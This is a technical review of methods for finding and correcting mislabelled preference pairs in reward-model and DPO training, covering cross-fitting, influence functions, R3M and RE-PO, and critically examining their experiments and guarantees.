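Reward models do memorize their training data. *Command A* (2025), Cohere's technical report on its language model, describes a catastrophic collapse in reward-model performance on a second epoch over the same data and attributes it to memorization. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) found that the training loss on the pairs with the strongest preferences quickly approached zero while the model learned surface patterns. *Command A* measured the harm to performance rather than to error detection, but screening for corrupted labels by their losses after several epochs would face the same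 memorization.

According to *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026), many methods for handling noisy labels rely on the observation that networks fit clean patterns before they memorize noise. These methods treat low-loss examples as clean or stop training early, when predictions begin to fluctuate. The paper notes that they often lack theoretical guarantees. They also depend on the label errors having no pattern. If annotators consistently favour long answers, a network can learn that rule as early as it learns the clean patterns.

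A model that filters its own training data can reinforce its early mistakes. Zhang and colleagues tested this on HH with 40% of the labels flipped, using RewardBench, a standard test of reward models. Their basic model scored 64.4%. Presenting the pairs in order of difficulty raised the score to 71.5%, but a model that also discarded pairs based on its own loss scored only 67.6%. Two models that selected low-loss pairs for each other scored 74.4% and raised the precision of error detection from 78% to 83%, although both still learned from the same corrupted dataset.

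### Judging each label with a model that has not seen it

Cross-fitting keeps a model from memorizing the label being checked. *ULF* (2022), a paper on automatically labelled text, builds on two cross-fitting methods, CrossWeigh and Cleanlab.

1. Divide the data into several parts.
2. Train a model on all the parts except one.
3. Compare its predictions with the labels in the part left out, and mark those that disagree.
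4. Repeat for every part, then start again with a new division.
5. Give less weight to labels that were marked repeatedly.

If one source produces many bad labels, dividing the data randomly spreads them over all the parts, and they distort every model. *ULF* therefore keeps everything from a source in the same part. For preference data, the source would be an annotator.

In *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026) used this kind of division to study memorization. They trained 25 reward models on different subsets of a dataset, dividing the data by user. For each pair, they compared the 20 models that had trained on it with the five that had not. The models had a high probability of classifying most pairs correctly after training on them, but did much worse on some pairs when those were held out.

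In one of the two datasets, the pairs with the largest gap often had a very short preferred response, sometimes a single word. The models had learned to favour long answers and memorized the exceptions. Cross-fitting would flag these pairs, which an ordinary loss screen would pass. But many of them may reflect honest preferences for a short answer. Verhoeven and colleagues show that memorization can hide unusual labels, but they planted no errors, so their results do not measure how many false labels cross-fitting would find.

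Cross-fitting also leaves flipped labels in each model's training data. If the flips are random, the held-out margin for the earlier example is still 1.05 instead of 2.20. If a group of annotators makes the same wrong choice, splitting the data by annotator removes only part of the group from each training set.

Some researchers have skipped this separation. *RLTHF* (2025) describes training a reward model on all the human labels in HH, then reversing the 25% of labels with negative margins. The resulting labels served as the ground truth for its experiments. Training on them gave better results than training on the originals, which suggests that the procedure corrected more labels than it spoiled. But any bias the model had learned would carry over into the new ground truth, and honest labels that contradicted the bias would be among the most likely to be reversed.

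### Random noise and systematic noise

The majority survives random flips because they are equally likely in both directions. Suppose instead that 60% of careful annotators prefer a short answer to a long one. Fatigue or a visual preference for length flips 30% of the labels for the short answer but only 5% of those for the long one. The recorded share for the short answer is

$$0.6\times0.70+0.4\times0.05=0.44.$$

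Overall, 20% of the labels are flipped, as before. Uniform flips at that rate would have left the short answer ahead with 56%, but these flips reverse the majority. The screen also fails, because a label for the short answer now has a loss of 0.82 and a label for the long one 0.58, so the honest majority's labels look more suspicious than the flipped ones.

*CleanRM* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) allows the chance of a flip to vary by example and direction. It notes that these rates generally cannot be identified from noisy labels alone, so it estimates them with a small set of clean labels. Its experiments use ratings of single responses instead of preference pairs, but the same problem arises with pairs, as the ten comparisons between A and C showed.

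A high rate of label changes can also be fairly harmless. In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (September 2026), Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias trained smaller reward models on preferences supplied by a 70-billion-parameter one. In the noiseless version, the response with the higher score always won. In the noisy version, they drew each winner at random according to the Bradley-Terry model, and 33.6% of the 300,000 labels differed from the noiseless ones.

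With and without noise, the best achievable quality grew roughly in proportion to $\sqrt{\log M}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons. For the smallest model, this curve explained 99.2% of the variation without noise and 95.1% with it. These percentages measure how well the curve fits, not how much the noise reduced quality.

The 33.6% of labels changed by Bradley-Terry noise is not comparable to the same share of uniform flips, because most of the changes occur in pairs with similar scores, where the choice matters least. A pair whose scores differ by 0.2 has a 45% chance of changing, while a pair whose scores differ by 3 has a 5% chance. The noisy labels also follow exactly the Bradley-Terry model used to fit the reward model, so with enough data the fit recovers the original score differences without shrinking them.

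Wu's test of targeted swaps seems to show the opposite. Wu swapped 30% of the HH labels, choosing either the pairs with the highest margins ("easy" pairs) or those with the lowest ("hard" pairs). Swapping the easy pairs left the reward signal largely intact, while swapping the hard ones nearly destroyed it. DeBERTa reversed 23% of its test predictions after the easy pairs were swapped and 40% after the hard ones were. Wu argues that the model learns most from the hard pairs.

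That result is difficult to explain with the Bradley-Terry model. If opinion on a pair is evenly split, the opposite label is just as plausible as the original, so swapping it should do little harm. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* reports that reversing the 20% of labels with the lowest preference strength even improved its reward model. Wu's test would need to be repeated before it could settle which errors matter most, but it does show that two datasets with the same share of swapped labels can produce very different models.

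Some systematic errors do little harm. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) found that systematic calibration errors in graded preferences made almost no difference to benchmark scores, while random labels lowered them steadily. An annotator who exaggerates the strength of every preference, for example, still picks the right response. Systematic errors are dangerous when they consistently favour the wrong response.

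### Disagreement is not an error rate

Preference labels can change when the same person or someone else judges a pair again. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged the same pairs again after three days, without seeing their earlier answers, and preferred the same response in 68.0% of 75 comparisons. In *TaP* (2025), where annotators could also declare a tie, agreement between different people was close to 80% on 300 samples. Wu asked 50 crowdworkers to judge pairs from HH, and their choices matched the existing labels only 56.1% of the time. These studies used different questions and answer options, so their figures can't be used to rank the datasets by quality.

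None of these numbers can be converted directly into a share of wrong labels. Suppose every question has a right answer and each of two judgments is independently wrong 20% of the time. They disagree when exactly one is wrong, which happens with probability $2\times0.2\times0.8=0.32$, so they agree 68% of the time. Now suppose nobody makes mistakes, but 80% of people sincerely prefer A and 20% prefer B. Two randomly chosen people also agree 68% of the time.

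High agreement doesn't prove that labels are accurate, because annotators can share a bias, and one annotator can repeat the same bias when labeling a comparison again. An annotator may give a different answer the second time because the two responses were close in quality or because they changed their mind.

Asking annotators to explain their choices is not a reliable check. In 200 trials, Wu showed participants the response they had rejected, told them they had chosen it, and asked them why. Participants pointed out the swap in only 18 trials. In another 42, their explanations drew on the content of the rejected response.

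## Finding flipped labels with influence functions

In *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, Min, Lee and colleagues (2025) used influence functions to search for bad labels in reward-model data. They estimated how much each training label raised the reward model's loss on a small set of trusted preference pairs, then flagged the labels that raised it most.

### Two planted biases

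Each of their two detection experiments used 15,000 training pairs from the helpful part of HH. To imitate annotators who favour long answers, they took 20% of the pairs and labelled the longer response in each as the preferred one. This reversed 984 labels, or 6.56% of the total.

The other experiment imitated annotators who favour sycophantic answers, which flatter the user or agree too readily. GPT-4o and Gemini-1.5-Pro rated the sycophancy of each response from 1 to 5. The researchers reversed a label if the rejected response scored higher than the preferred one, but by less than 1.5 points. This changed 4.17% of the labels, or about 625.

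The trusted pairs came from HH's validation data. For length, the researchers used the 2,629 pairs in which annotators preferred the shorter response. For sycophancy, they used 171 pairs in which annotators preferred the less sycophantic one. These labels run against the planted bias, but they may contain other errors.

### The formula

The estimated influence of training label $i$ on the trusted loss is

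$$I_i=-\,\underbrace{\nabla L_{\text{val}}^{\mathsf T}}_{\text{validation gradient}}\ \underbrace{H^{-1}}_{\text{inverse curvature}}\ \underbrace{\nabla \ell_i}_{\text{training-label gradient}}.$$

As in the Chatbot Arena analysis, the last two terms estimate how the parameters would shift if label $i$ had slightly more weight. The inverse curvature matrix makes the shift smaller in directions where the other labels constrain the parameters more strongly. The validation gradient converts the shift into a change in the trusted loss. A positive result means the extra weight would make the model worse on the trusted pairs.

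For a reward model, let $v_i=\nabla r(x_i,y_w)-\nabla r(x_i,y_l)$, the direction in which the parameters must move to widen the margin of pair $i$ fastest. The gradient of the pair's loss is $-(1-\sigma(m_i))\,v_i$, so

$$I_i=-\big(1-\sigma(m_i)\big)\sum_{j\,\in\,\text{trusted}}\big(1-\sigma(m_j)\big)\,v_j^{\mathsf T}H^{-1}v_i.$$

Flipping a label reverses $v_i$, so if a pair resembles the trusted ones, its correct label tends to have a negative influence and its flipped label a positive one.

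### Making the computation affordable

The curvature matrix has a row and a column for every trained parameter. Min and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original network and trains small added matrices. That left 42 million parameters to train, but the curvature matrix would still have about $1.8\times10^{15}$ entries.

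They avoided building it with an approximation called DataInf. It treats the curvature as an average of simple matrices, one per training label, and averages their inverses instead of inverting their average. If $g_k$ is the gradient for label $k$ and $\lambda$ is a positive constant, this gives

$$H^{-1}\approx\frac{1}{n\lambda}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\left(I-\frac{g_k g_k^{\mathsf T}}{\lambda+g_k^{\mathsf T}g_k}\right).$$

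Computing each influence then requires only dot products between gradients. But each gradient takes up 160 megabytes, so the researchers compressed them in three steps.

1. Shuffle the entries into a random order, the same for every gradient.
2. Multiply each entry by a random sign, again the same for every gradient.
3. Divide the result into 65,536 equal bins and add up the entries in each.

In the dot product of two compressed gradients, the products of mismatched entries have random signs and cancel on average, so the result stays close to the original dot product. Compression took 11.1 hours and reduced the storage for 100,000 pairs from 15.6 terabytes to 24.4 gigabytes. Calculating the influences took another 92 seconds. DataInf alone took 28.8 hours and detected the planted flips about equally well.

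The error in DataInf may grow with the size of the model. The exact calculation needed to check that error takes too much compute to run on a large language model.

*Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a faster substitute for calculating influences. The researchers trained a second model on the validation pairs and compared each training pair's loss under the two models. For 5,000 pairs and a model with about a billion parameters, this took five minutes on one processor, while calculating influences took ten hours, even with the curvature matrix left out.

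### How many flips it found

The detection score in the table is the chance that a flipped label ranks as more suspicious than an unflipped one. The false-alarm rate is the share of unflipped labels flagged when the cutoff is set to catch 80% of the flipped ones.

| Method | Length: score | Length: false alarms | Sycophancy: score | Sycophancy: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Influence | 0.800 | 33.6% | 0.711 | 51.1% |
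| Fitted probability | 0.616 | 63.9% | 0.585 | 70.3% |
| Entropy | 0.589 | 66.7% | 0.533 | 72.2% |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.582 | 69.7% | 0.533 | 77.0% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.576 | 72.3% | 0.560 | 76.3% |

Fitted probability is the usual screen for surprising labels. Entropy measures how undecided the model is between the two responses. The last two methods measure how far a training pair lies from the trusted pairs in the network's internal representation. Min and colleagues gave these two an advantage by reporting results from the layer that worked best, but influence functions still performed much better.

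They also showed GPT-4o and Gemini-1.5-Pro three examples and asked them to pick the more helpful response in each pair. These judges give a verdict rather than a detection score, so influence was compared with each of them at the same false-alarm rate. Influence caught more flips than either judge. For length, the margin was 5.3% over GPT-4o and 25.6% over Gemini, and for sycophancy it was 14.8% and 11.9%. Both judges date from 2024, and current models may do better.

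Even the best method flags many unflipped labels, because flips are rare. To catch 80% of the length flips, someone would have to check about 5,500 of the 15,000 labels, and only 14% of those would be planted flips. Catching the same share of sycophancy flips would mean checking about 7,800 labels, of which only 6% would be planted flips.

The comparison omits a simple baseline for length bias, which is to flag every label that favours the longer response. This would catch every planted flip. Annotators preferred the longer response in about 57% of HH's validation pairs. If the training pairs are similar, the baseline would score about 0.7, below influence functions but above every other method in the table. Much of the advantage of influence functions over those methods may therefore come from knowing which bias to look for.

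### Flips that the model has memorized

The factor $1-\sigma(m_i)$ makes the method unreliable once the model has memorized a flip. Suppose a flipped label has a fitted probability of 0.05, so the factor is 0.95. If further training raises the probability to 0.99, the factor drops to 0.01. With everything else unchanged, the estimated influence is 95 times smaller.

A memorized flip can then rank below an honest label. Suppose the rest of the formula equals 2 for the flip and 0.1 for an honest label with a fitted probability of 0.6. The honest label scores 0.04. The flip scores 1.9 before the model memorizes it and 0.02 afterwards.

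An exact calculation could partly make up for this, because a confidently fitted pair also adds little curvature, and the inverse is large where the curvature is small. But the constant $\lambda$ in DataInf caps its approximate inverse at $1/\lambda$ in any direction, which limits the compensation.

*Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2022) calls the problem a low-loss penalty. In *Identifying a Training-Set Attack's Target Using Renormalized Influence Estimation* (2022), Hammoudeh and Lowd show that it can hide whole groups of related examples. They correct for this by rescaling every gradient to unit length, which cancels the factor $1-\sigma(m_i)$, so the flip contributes the same gradient at 0.99 as at 0.05. Another option is to add up influences from several points during training, since a flip may have had a high loss before the model memorized it.

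Min and colleagues used neither remedy. They calculated influences from the final model, after four passes through the data.

### Why trusted labels expose a group of flips

Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, brought influence functions from statistics to neural networks and showed how to look for bad labels without a trusted set. They estimated each example's self-influence, which is how much the loss on that example would rise if it were removed from the training data. They then flipped a random 10% of the labels in a dataset of 4,147 emails, and found the flips faster by checking the emails with the highest self-influence first than by starting with those with the highest loss.

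Self-influence can fail when flips are similar, as in the ten comparisons between responses A and C. If C's fitted chance of winning is $p$, a flip has a self-influence of $(1-p)/(10p)$ and an honest label has $p/(10(1-p))$. Each is a tenth of the label's squared standardized residual, so self-influence has the same masking and swamping problems as the residual.

We now add one trusted label, outside the training data, in which A beats C. The last two columns of the table give each training label's influence on the loss for that trusted label.

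| Flipped labels | Self-influence of a flip | Self-influence of an honest label | Trusted-loss influence of a flip | Trusted-loss influence of an honest label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.01 | +0.10 | −0.01 |
| 5 | 0.10 | 0.10 | +0.10 | −0.10 |
| 9 | 0.01 | 0.90 | +0.10 | −0.90 |

When nine of the ten labels are flipped, self-influence singles out the only unflipped one, but the influence on the trusted loss still has the right sign for all ten. Removing one flip would move C's score in the right direction, which the trusted label determines, even with the other flips in place. The flips also make the model more wrong about the trusted label, which increases that label's weight in the formula.

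The sizes of influence estimates are less reliable than their signs, because the effects of similar labels do not simply add up. This is a bigger problem for predicting the effect of removing labels than for choosing which labels to check.

An experiment that flipped labels in only one direction gave similar results. In *Detecting labeling bias using influence functions*, Jørgensen, Weng and Bigdeli (2026) relabelled 20% of the handwritten nines in an image dataset as fours. They calculated each training image's average influence on the test images the model got wrong. One cutoff on this average caught almost 90% of the flips and flagged only 0.4% of the other images. On chest X-rays, where they calculated the curvature for the network's last layer only, the flipped labels again tended to score higher but were much less clearly separated from the rest.

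### When the trusted set is biased or too narrow

If the trusted label in the ten-comparison example is wrongly recorded as C beating A, every influence changes sign and the method flags the honest labels. If the trusted set has no comparisons involving C, all ten influences are zero.

Min and colleagues found the same pattern in HH. When they replaced the trusted pairs with pairs where annotators preferred the longer response, the detection score for length bias fell from 0.800 to 0.202, and the method ranked most flipped labels as more helpful than the unflipped ones. Using both kinds of pair worked better than chance but worse than using the original trusted pairs alone.

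Coverage also matters. They tried 145 pairs from HelpSteer2 in which the more helpful response was the shorter one. The prompts are more varied than HH's, and a newer model wrote the responses. The score was 0.620, only slightly above the usual screen's. By contrast, 50 targeted pairs from HH worked about as well as the full set for length, and 100 were enough for sycophancy.

To build a targeted set, the developer must already suspect a particular bias. In *Influence Functions for Preference Dataset Pruning*, Fein and Aranguiz-Dias (2025) instead used 100 randomly chosen pairs of summaries. Removing the 10% of training pairs with the most harmful estimated influence raised their reward model's accuracy by 1.5%, which was not statistically significant.

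Labels that agree too closely with an imperfect validation set are also suspect. Zhang and colleagues divided 5,000 UltraFeedback pairs into thirds by their influence on 3,000 validation pairs from the same dataset, then continued DPO training on each third. The least helpful third made the model worse on held-out pairs, the most helpful third led to overfitting, and the middle third gave the best results. The researchers attribute this to the subjectivity of the validation labels, which makes them an imperfect guide to what people prefer.

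### Relabelling and real labels

To see whether detection improves the reward model, Min and colleagues reversed the labels with the most harmful influence and retrained the model. In the sycophancy experiment, reversing 6.26% of the labels raised accuracy on the trusted pairs from 55.6% to 71.9%. A model trained on the original HH labels reached 62.6%. The test favours the method, however, because they had used the same pairs to choose which labels to reverse. On pairs in which annotators had preferred the more sycophantic response, accuracy fell from 74% to 68%.

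The length results are hard to interpret. Reversing 9.84% of the labels raised accuracy from 49.9% to 64.1% on pairs where the preferred response was the shorter one, but lowered it from 44.9% to 38.1% on the rest. Overall accuracy, weighted by the number of pairs, was between 47% and 49% for every model, including the one trained on the original labels. That is slightly worse than guessing, so these figures do not show that relabelling produced a better reward model.

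A check of real labels is more persuasive. The researchers trained on HH without planting any flips and took the 100 pairs whose labels had the most harmful influence in each experiment. Four people, including two of the researchers, judged these pairs and 100 random ones without seeing the original labels.

| Labels checked | Judges disagreed with label | Judges agreed | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length, most harmful | 47 | 38 | 15 |
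| Length, random | 13 | 69 | 18 |
| Sycophancy, most harmful | 55 | 36 | 9 |
| Sycophancy, random | 33 | 59 | 8 |

In one flagged pair, a user asked whom to call when locked out of a car. The original annotator preferred a long answer about a jump-start app to a short one that suggested roadside assistance. Other disagreements may be matters of taste, and in both experiments the judges upheld more than a third of the flagged labels. Automatically reversing every flagged label would therefore introduce new errors.

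### Correcting a labeller's strategy

In another experiment, Min and colleagues used influence to correct how a labeller judges responses. They simulated an expert, Alice, who had time to label only 432 pairs, and a less skilled labeller, Bob, who labelled 8,218. Each labeller preferred the response with the higher weighted sum of HelpSteer2's human ratings for correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Alice's weights emphasized correctness and penalized verbosity, while Bob's rewarded verbosity. They tried five sets of weights for Bob, whose labels initially matched Alice's strategy about 73% of the time.

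They corrected Bob's weights in four steps.

1. Train a reward model on Bob's labels.
2. Calculate the influence of each label on the loss for Alice's pairs.
3. Mark the more harmful half of Bob's labels as probably wrong and the other half as probably right.
4. For each pair, subtract the rejected response's four ratings from the preferred one's. Find the weights that best separate the two halves on these differences, and give them to Bob.

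This works because a label agrees with Alice when her weighted sum of the four differences is positive. Bob can therefore infer her weights from the boundary between right and wrong labels, without seeing the weights or the ratings for her pairs.

Bob's agreement with Alice rose by 15.8%, and the reward model's accuracy by 2.2%. When the researchers replaced influence with nearest neighbours or Mahalanobis distance, both measures fell. About 50 of Alice's pairs were enough for a good correction.

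The experiment used simulated labellers and assumed that Alice and Bob would give every response the same four ratings and differ only in how they weigh them. Real annotators may also disagree about whether an answer is correct, and new weights would not fix that disagreement. They would also have to work out from a few examples what to change, whereas the simulated Bob received new weights calculated from all 8,218 labels.

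## Treating corrupted labels as sparse errors: R3M

R3M (Robust Reward Modeling for RLHF) doesn't need the trusted pairs that influence functions needed to expose the planted flips. In *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, Bukharin, Hong and colleagues (2024) gave every preference label its own error term, assumed that few of these terms differ from zero, and fitted them together with the reward model. Xu and colleagues had earlier done this for votes on video quality, using least squares instead of the Bradley-Terry model.

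*Robust Logistic Regression using Shift Parameters* (Tibshirani, 2013), which predates R3M, also adds an error term for each label, because filters trained on noisy labels suffer from masking and swamping. One test used gene measurements from 62 tissue samples, nine of which biologists suspected were mislabelled. The method flagged seven of those nine and no others.

### How the error terms work

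R3M changes the probability of a recorded label from $\sigma(m)$ to $\sigma(m+\delta)$, where $m$ is the margin and $\delta$ is the label's error term. A positive $\delta$ makes the label more probable than the two scores imply, so the scores no longer have to account for it alone. With the reward model held fixed, the best $\delta$ minimizes

$$-\log\sigma(m+\delta)+\lambda|\delta|.$$

A negative $\delta$ would make the label less probable and still incur the penalty, so the best value is never negative. For positive $\delta$, the derivative is $\lambda-[1-\sigma(m+\delta)]$. Setting it to zero gives $\sigma(m+\delta)=1-\lambda$, or $m+\delta=\log(1/\lambda-1)$. The update is therefore

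$$\delta=\max\left\{\log\left(\frac1\lambda-1\right)-m,\ 0\right\}.$$

Training alternates between applying this formula and taking a gradient step on the reward model. Applying the formula adds almost no computation. The same method works for DPO, with the difference in implicit rewards as the margin.

R3M thus flags a label exactly when its margin is below $\log(1/\lambda-1)$, that is, when the model gives the label a probability below $1-\lambda$. Every flagged label has a pull of $1-\sigma(m+\delta)=\lambda$. Unflagged labels keep their usual pull, $1-\sigma(m)$, which is at most $\lambda$. As in linear regression, the penalty amounts to a Huber-type loss, which caps the effect of a label's residual but not the effect of its leverage.

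### What the choice of λ does

With $\lambda=0.2$, the threshold is $\log 4$, or about 1.39, so R3M flags every label to which the model assigns a probability below 80%. These include many correct labels on close pairs. A correct label with a margin of 1 gets an error term of 0.39, and a flipped label with a margin of −3 gets 4.39, but both have a pull of 0.2. In an ordinary fit, their pulls would be 0.27 and 0.95.

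With $\lambda=0.5$, the threshold is zero, so R3M flags only labels that contradict the model's ranking. The correct label's pull stays at 0.27, and the flipped label's pull is 0.5.

The ten comparisons that C truly loses to A, $f$ of which have flipped labels, show how this choice affects masking. At the best fit, the total pull of the flipped labels balances that of the unflipped ones. When the flipped labels are in the minority and the cap applies to them, C's fitted chance of beating A is $\lambda f/(10-f)$.

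| Flipped labels | Ordinary fit | R3M, λ = 0.2 | R3M, λ = 0.5 | R3M, λ = 0.85 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.02, flags the flip | 0.06, flags the flip | 0.09, flags the flip |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.05, flags both flips | 0.13, flags both flips | 0.20, flags nothing |
| 4 | 0.40 | 0.13, flags all four flips | 0.33, flags all four flips | 0.40, flags nothing |
| 6 | 0.60 | 0.87, flags the four honest labels | 0.67, flags the four honest labels | 0.60, flags nothing |
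| 9 | 0.90 | 0.98, flags the honest label | 0.94, flags the honest label | 0.91, flags the honest label |

At $\lambda=0.85$, R3M detects a single flipped label, but two flipped labels mask each other. With lower values of $\lambda$, it detects flipped labels as long as they are in the minority, but it flags the correct labels once most labels are flipped.

Lower values of $\lambda$ also distort estimates from clean data. If C wins two of ten uncorrupted comparisons, setting $\lambda=0.5$ flags both wins and reduces C's estimated chance of winning from 20% to 12.5%. More data with the same split would not correct this.

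The error term grows steadily as the margin falls, so ranking labels by error term gives the same order as ranking them by loss under the same model. R3M can therefore improve on the usual screen only by reducing distortion in the fit.

### What the theorem guarantees

The theorem covers a simplified case with finitely many prompts and responses and a separate score for each combination. Let $d$ be the number of scores, $n$ the number of labels and $s$ the number of labels whose true error term is not zero. The theorem assumes that no true error term exceeds a constant $C$ in size, that the scores add up to zero and that the sum of their squares stays below another constant. Write $\Delta_i$ for the true difference between the two scores in pair $i$, and put hats on the estimates. With $\lambda=1/n$, the theorem states that with overwhelming probability

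$$\frac1n\sum_i(\hat\Delta_i-\Delta_i)^2+\frac1n\sum_i(\hat\delta_i-\delta_i)^2\ \le\ \frac{4}{\gamma^2}\left(\frac{4s}{n}+\frac{C_0d}{n}\right),$$

where $C_0$ is a constant and $\gamma$ depends on the assumed limits. If $s$ is no larger than $d$, the bound shrinks as fast as it would with clean data.

The bound shrinks to zero only if the share of corrupted labels also shrinks to zero. Since $\gamma$ is at most one quarter, a dataset with 10% corrupted labels has a bound of at least 25.6. That allows a typical error of about 5 in the score differences, and a difference of 5 already corresponds to a 99% preference.

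The theorem also bounds only the average error, so it does not guarantee that R3M flags the right labels. Setting every error term to zero flags no labels, yet the average squared error in those terms is at most $sC^2/n$, which is also small when corruption is rare. The abstract nevertheless says that R3M can "identify outliers". The corresponding result for video votes did guarantee finding the bad votes, but only under extra conditions on the pattern they leave in the residuals.

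The choice $\lambda=1/n$ raises another problem, which remains in the version published at the NeurIPS conference. The objective in the theorem averages the log-likelihood over the $n$ labels but does not divide the penalty by $n$. Raising one error term slightly above zero therefore changes the objective at the rate

$$\lambda-\frac{1-\sigma(m_i)}{n}=\frac{\sigma(m_i)}{n}>0.$$

Increasing any error term makes the objective worse, so every error term appears to stay at zero, and R3M reduces to ordinary fitting. The update formula omits the averaging, so the same penalty becomes $\lambda=1$ in it, and the threshold becomes minus infinity. Setting $\lambda=1/n$ in the formula would flag nearly every label, and the penalty would then be too small for the proof.

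With this $\lambda$, the theorem describes the ordinary method, so even if it is true, it gives no reason to prefer R3M. The theorem also does not cover the values used in the experiments, which were between 0.1 and 0.9 in the update formula.

### Simulated robots

Bukharin and colleagues trained three simulated robots, HalfCheetah, Ant and Hopper, on preferences between short clips of movement. They generated the labels from the true reward and corrupted them in three ways, each at three strengths.

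- The "stochastic" annotator chose at random according to the Bradley-Terry model, with the score difference divided by 1, 2 or 3.
- The "myopic" annotator gave more weight to the end of a clip.
- The "irrational" annotator got the clearest cases wrong. In each batch of 64 pairs, the researchers flipped the 4, 8 or 16 with the largest true difference in reward.

R3M had a higher average return than the standard loss in 26 of the 27 combinations. The table gives the results for the irrational annotator, averaged over ten runs, where 1 equals the return from training on the true reward.

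| Labels flipped | HalfCheetah: standard | HalfCheetah: R3M | Ant: standard | Ant: R3M | Hopper: standard | Hopper: R3M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.25% | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.19 | 0.29 |
| 12.5% | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.15 | 0.19 |
| 25% | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.26 | 0.08 | 0.16 |

With a quarter of the labels flipped, R3M did slightly better than the standard loss, but both mostly failed. Many of the differences are small compared with the variation between runs. For HalfCheetah at 25%, the standard deviations were 0.25 and 0.29.

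R3M made some of its largest gains when the noise was not sparse. When the stochastic annotator's score differences were halved, R3M raised Ant's return from 0.67 to 0.85 and Hopper's from 0.41 to 0.65. Both results used $\lambda=0.1$, which flags every label with a fitted probability below 90%, so the gains more likely came from the flatter loss than from finding a few bad labels.

The comparison also favoured R3M. The researchers chose each method's settings using the robot's true return, which a developer would not normally know, and they tried nine values of $\lambda$ for R3M. The best value ranged from 0.1 to 0.9 across the tests.

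### Language models

For language tasks, Bukharin and colleagues combined R3M with DPO and trained Llama-2-7B on HH dialogues and on human comparisons of Reddit summaries. Claude 3 Sonnet compared answers to 800 prompts from after preference training with answers from the model before it. An answer won only if Claude preferred it in both orders. The table shows win rates without any added label flips, with the reported intervals over three runs.

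| Method | Dialogue | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 57.2% ± 3.9 | 60.0% ± 1.0 |
| R3M with DPO | 63.5% ± 3.2 | 62.3% ± 0.2 |
| SLiC-HF, a different preference loss | 62.6% ± 1.5 | 59.5% ± 0.5 |
| DPO, filter by margin, DPO again | 53.3% ± 0.7 | 63.2% ± 0.7 |

R3M beat plain DPO on both tasks, although the intervals for dialogue overlap. Filtering did slightly better on summaries but worse than plain DPO on dialogue, and it required twice as much training. When the researchers flipped a random 10% or 20% of the labels, R3M again beat DPO on both tasks.

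R3M flagged 1.2% of the dialogue labels and 10.8% of the summary labels. Bukharin and colleagues take this as a sign that both datasets contain noisy preferences, and that the summary dataset may contain more. But these percentages also depend on $\lambda$ and on how far training has spread the margins. With $\lambda=0.8$, if the model had correctly learned that a tenth of people prefer a response, R3M would flag every honest vote for it.

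The evidence on detection is limited. In the robot tests, corrupted labels were much more common among flagged pairs than among unflagged ones, but the researchers show this for only one strength of each noise type. They do not report recall, so we don't know how many corrupted labels R3M missed. On real data, Claude 3 agreed less often with flagged labels than with unflagged ones. The researchers could have counted how many of the random flips in the language data R3M caught and missed, but they report only the quality of the trained models.

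### RE-PO: a probability for each label

Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *RE-PO*, estimate the probability that each label is correct. They give each annotator a reliability $\eta$, the chance that the annotator records the true preference. If the model gives the recorded label a probability of $\sigma(m)$, Bayes' rule gives the confidence

$$w=\frac{\sigma(m)\,\eta}{\sigma(m)\,\eta+(1-\sigma(m))(1-\eta)}=\sigma\left(m+\log\frac{\eta}{1-\eta}\right).$$

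Training repeats three steps for each batch.

1. Calculate $w$ for every label.
2. Update the language model on both possible labels for each pair, giving the recorded one a weight of $w$ and the opposite one a weight of $1-w$.
3. Move each annotator's reliability towards the average confidence in their labels.

The net pull of a label is $w-\sigma(m)$. The table compares it with the pull under the other methods.

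| Margin | Ordinary loss | R3M, λ = 0.2 | R3M, λ = 0.5 | RE-PO, η = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.23 |
| −1 | 0.73 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| −3 | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.26 |
| −5 | 0.99 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.05 |

Under RE-PO, the pull of a very surprising label falls towards zero, so the loss is redescending. When $\eta$ is above one half, $w$ is always larger than $\sigma(m)$, so such a label still pulls the model in its recorded direction, but very weakly. Cao and colleagues say that a confidence near zero reverses the direction of training, but the formula does not support this for these values of $\eta$.

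One example prompt asked for the topic of a text about a Korean film, given as only a number. Both responses gave the right number, 13. The response labelled as preferred then invented and answered further questions, some wrongly, while the other added only a short explanation. RE-PO gave this label a confidence of about 0.037. If the reliability was 0.9, its starting value, the margin must have been about −5.5.

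The data in that example, which are based on UltraFeedback prompts, do not identify annotators, so all the labels shared one reliability. In that case $w$ depends only on the margin, and RE-PO, like R3M, ranks labels in the same order as their losses. When annotators are identified, RE-PO can also use differences in their reliability. On MultiPref, which has 227 annotators, it estimated high reliability for most of them and much lower reliability for a minority.

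On AlpacaEval 2, an automatic test of answers, RE-PO raised the length-adjusted win rate of DPO from 28.5% to 35.5% for Mistral-7B and from 40.8% to 44.1% for Llama-3-8B. With MultiPref labels, the gains were 3.0 and 4.4 points. The 7-point gain for Mistral depended on setting the initial reliability to 0.9. Initial values of 0.55, 0.75 or 0.99 gave win rates of about 31%.

Cao and colleagues also added known amounts of noise to copies of a dataset, and RE-PO's reliability estimates followed the true values closely. This tests how well RE-PO estimates each annotator's share of bad labels, but not whether it identifies which labels are bad. They prove that repeated updates recover an annotator's true reliability if the model's probabilities already match people's true preferences. Masking cannot occur under that assumption, because the bad labels have not distorted the model. They warn that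 a badly misaligned starting model could give wrong labels high confidence.

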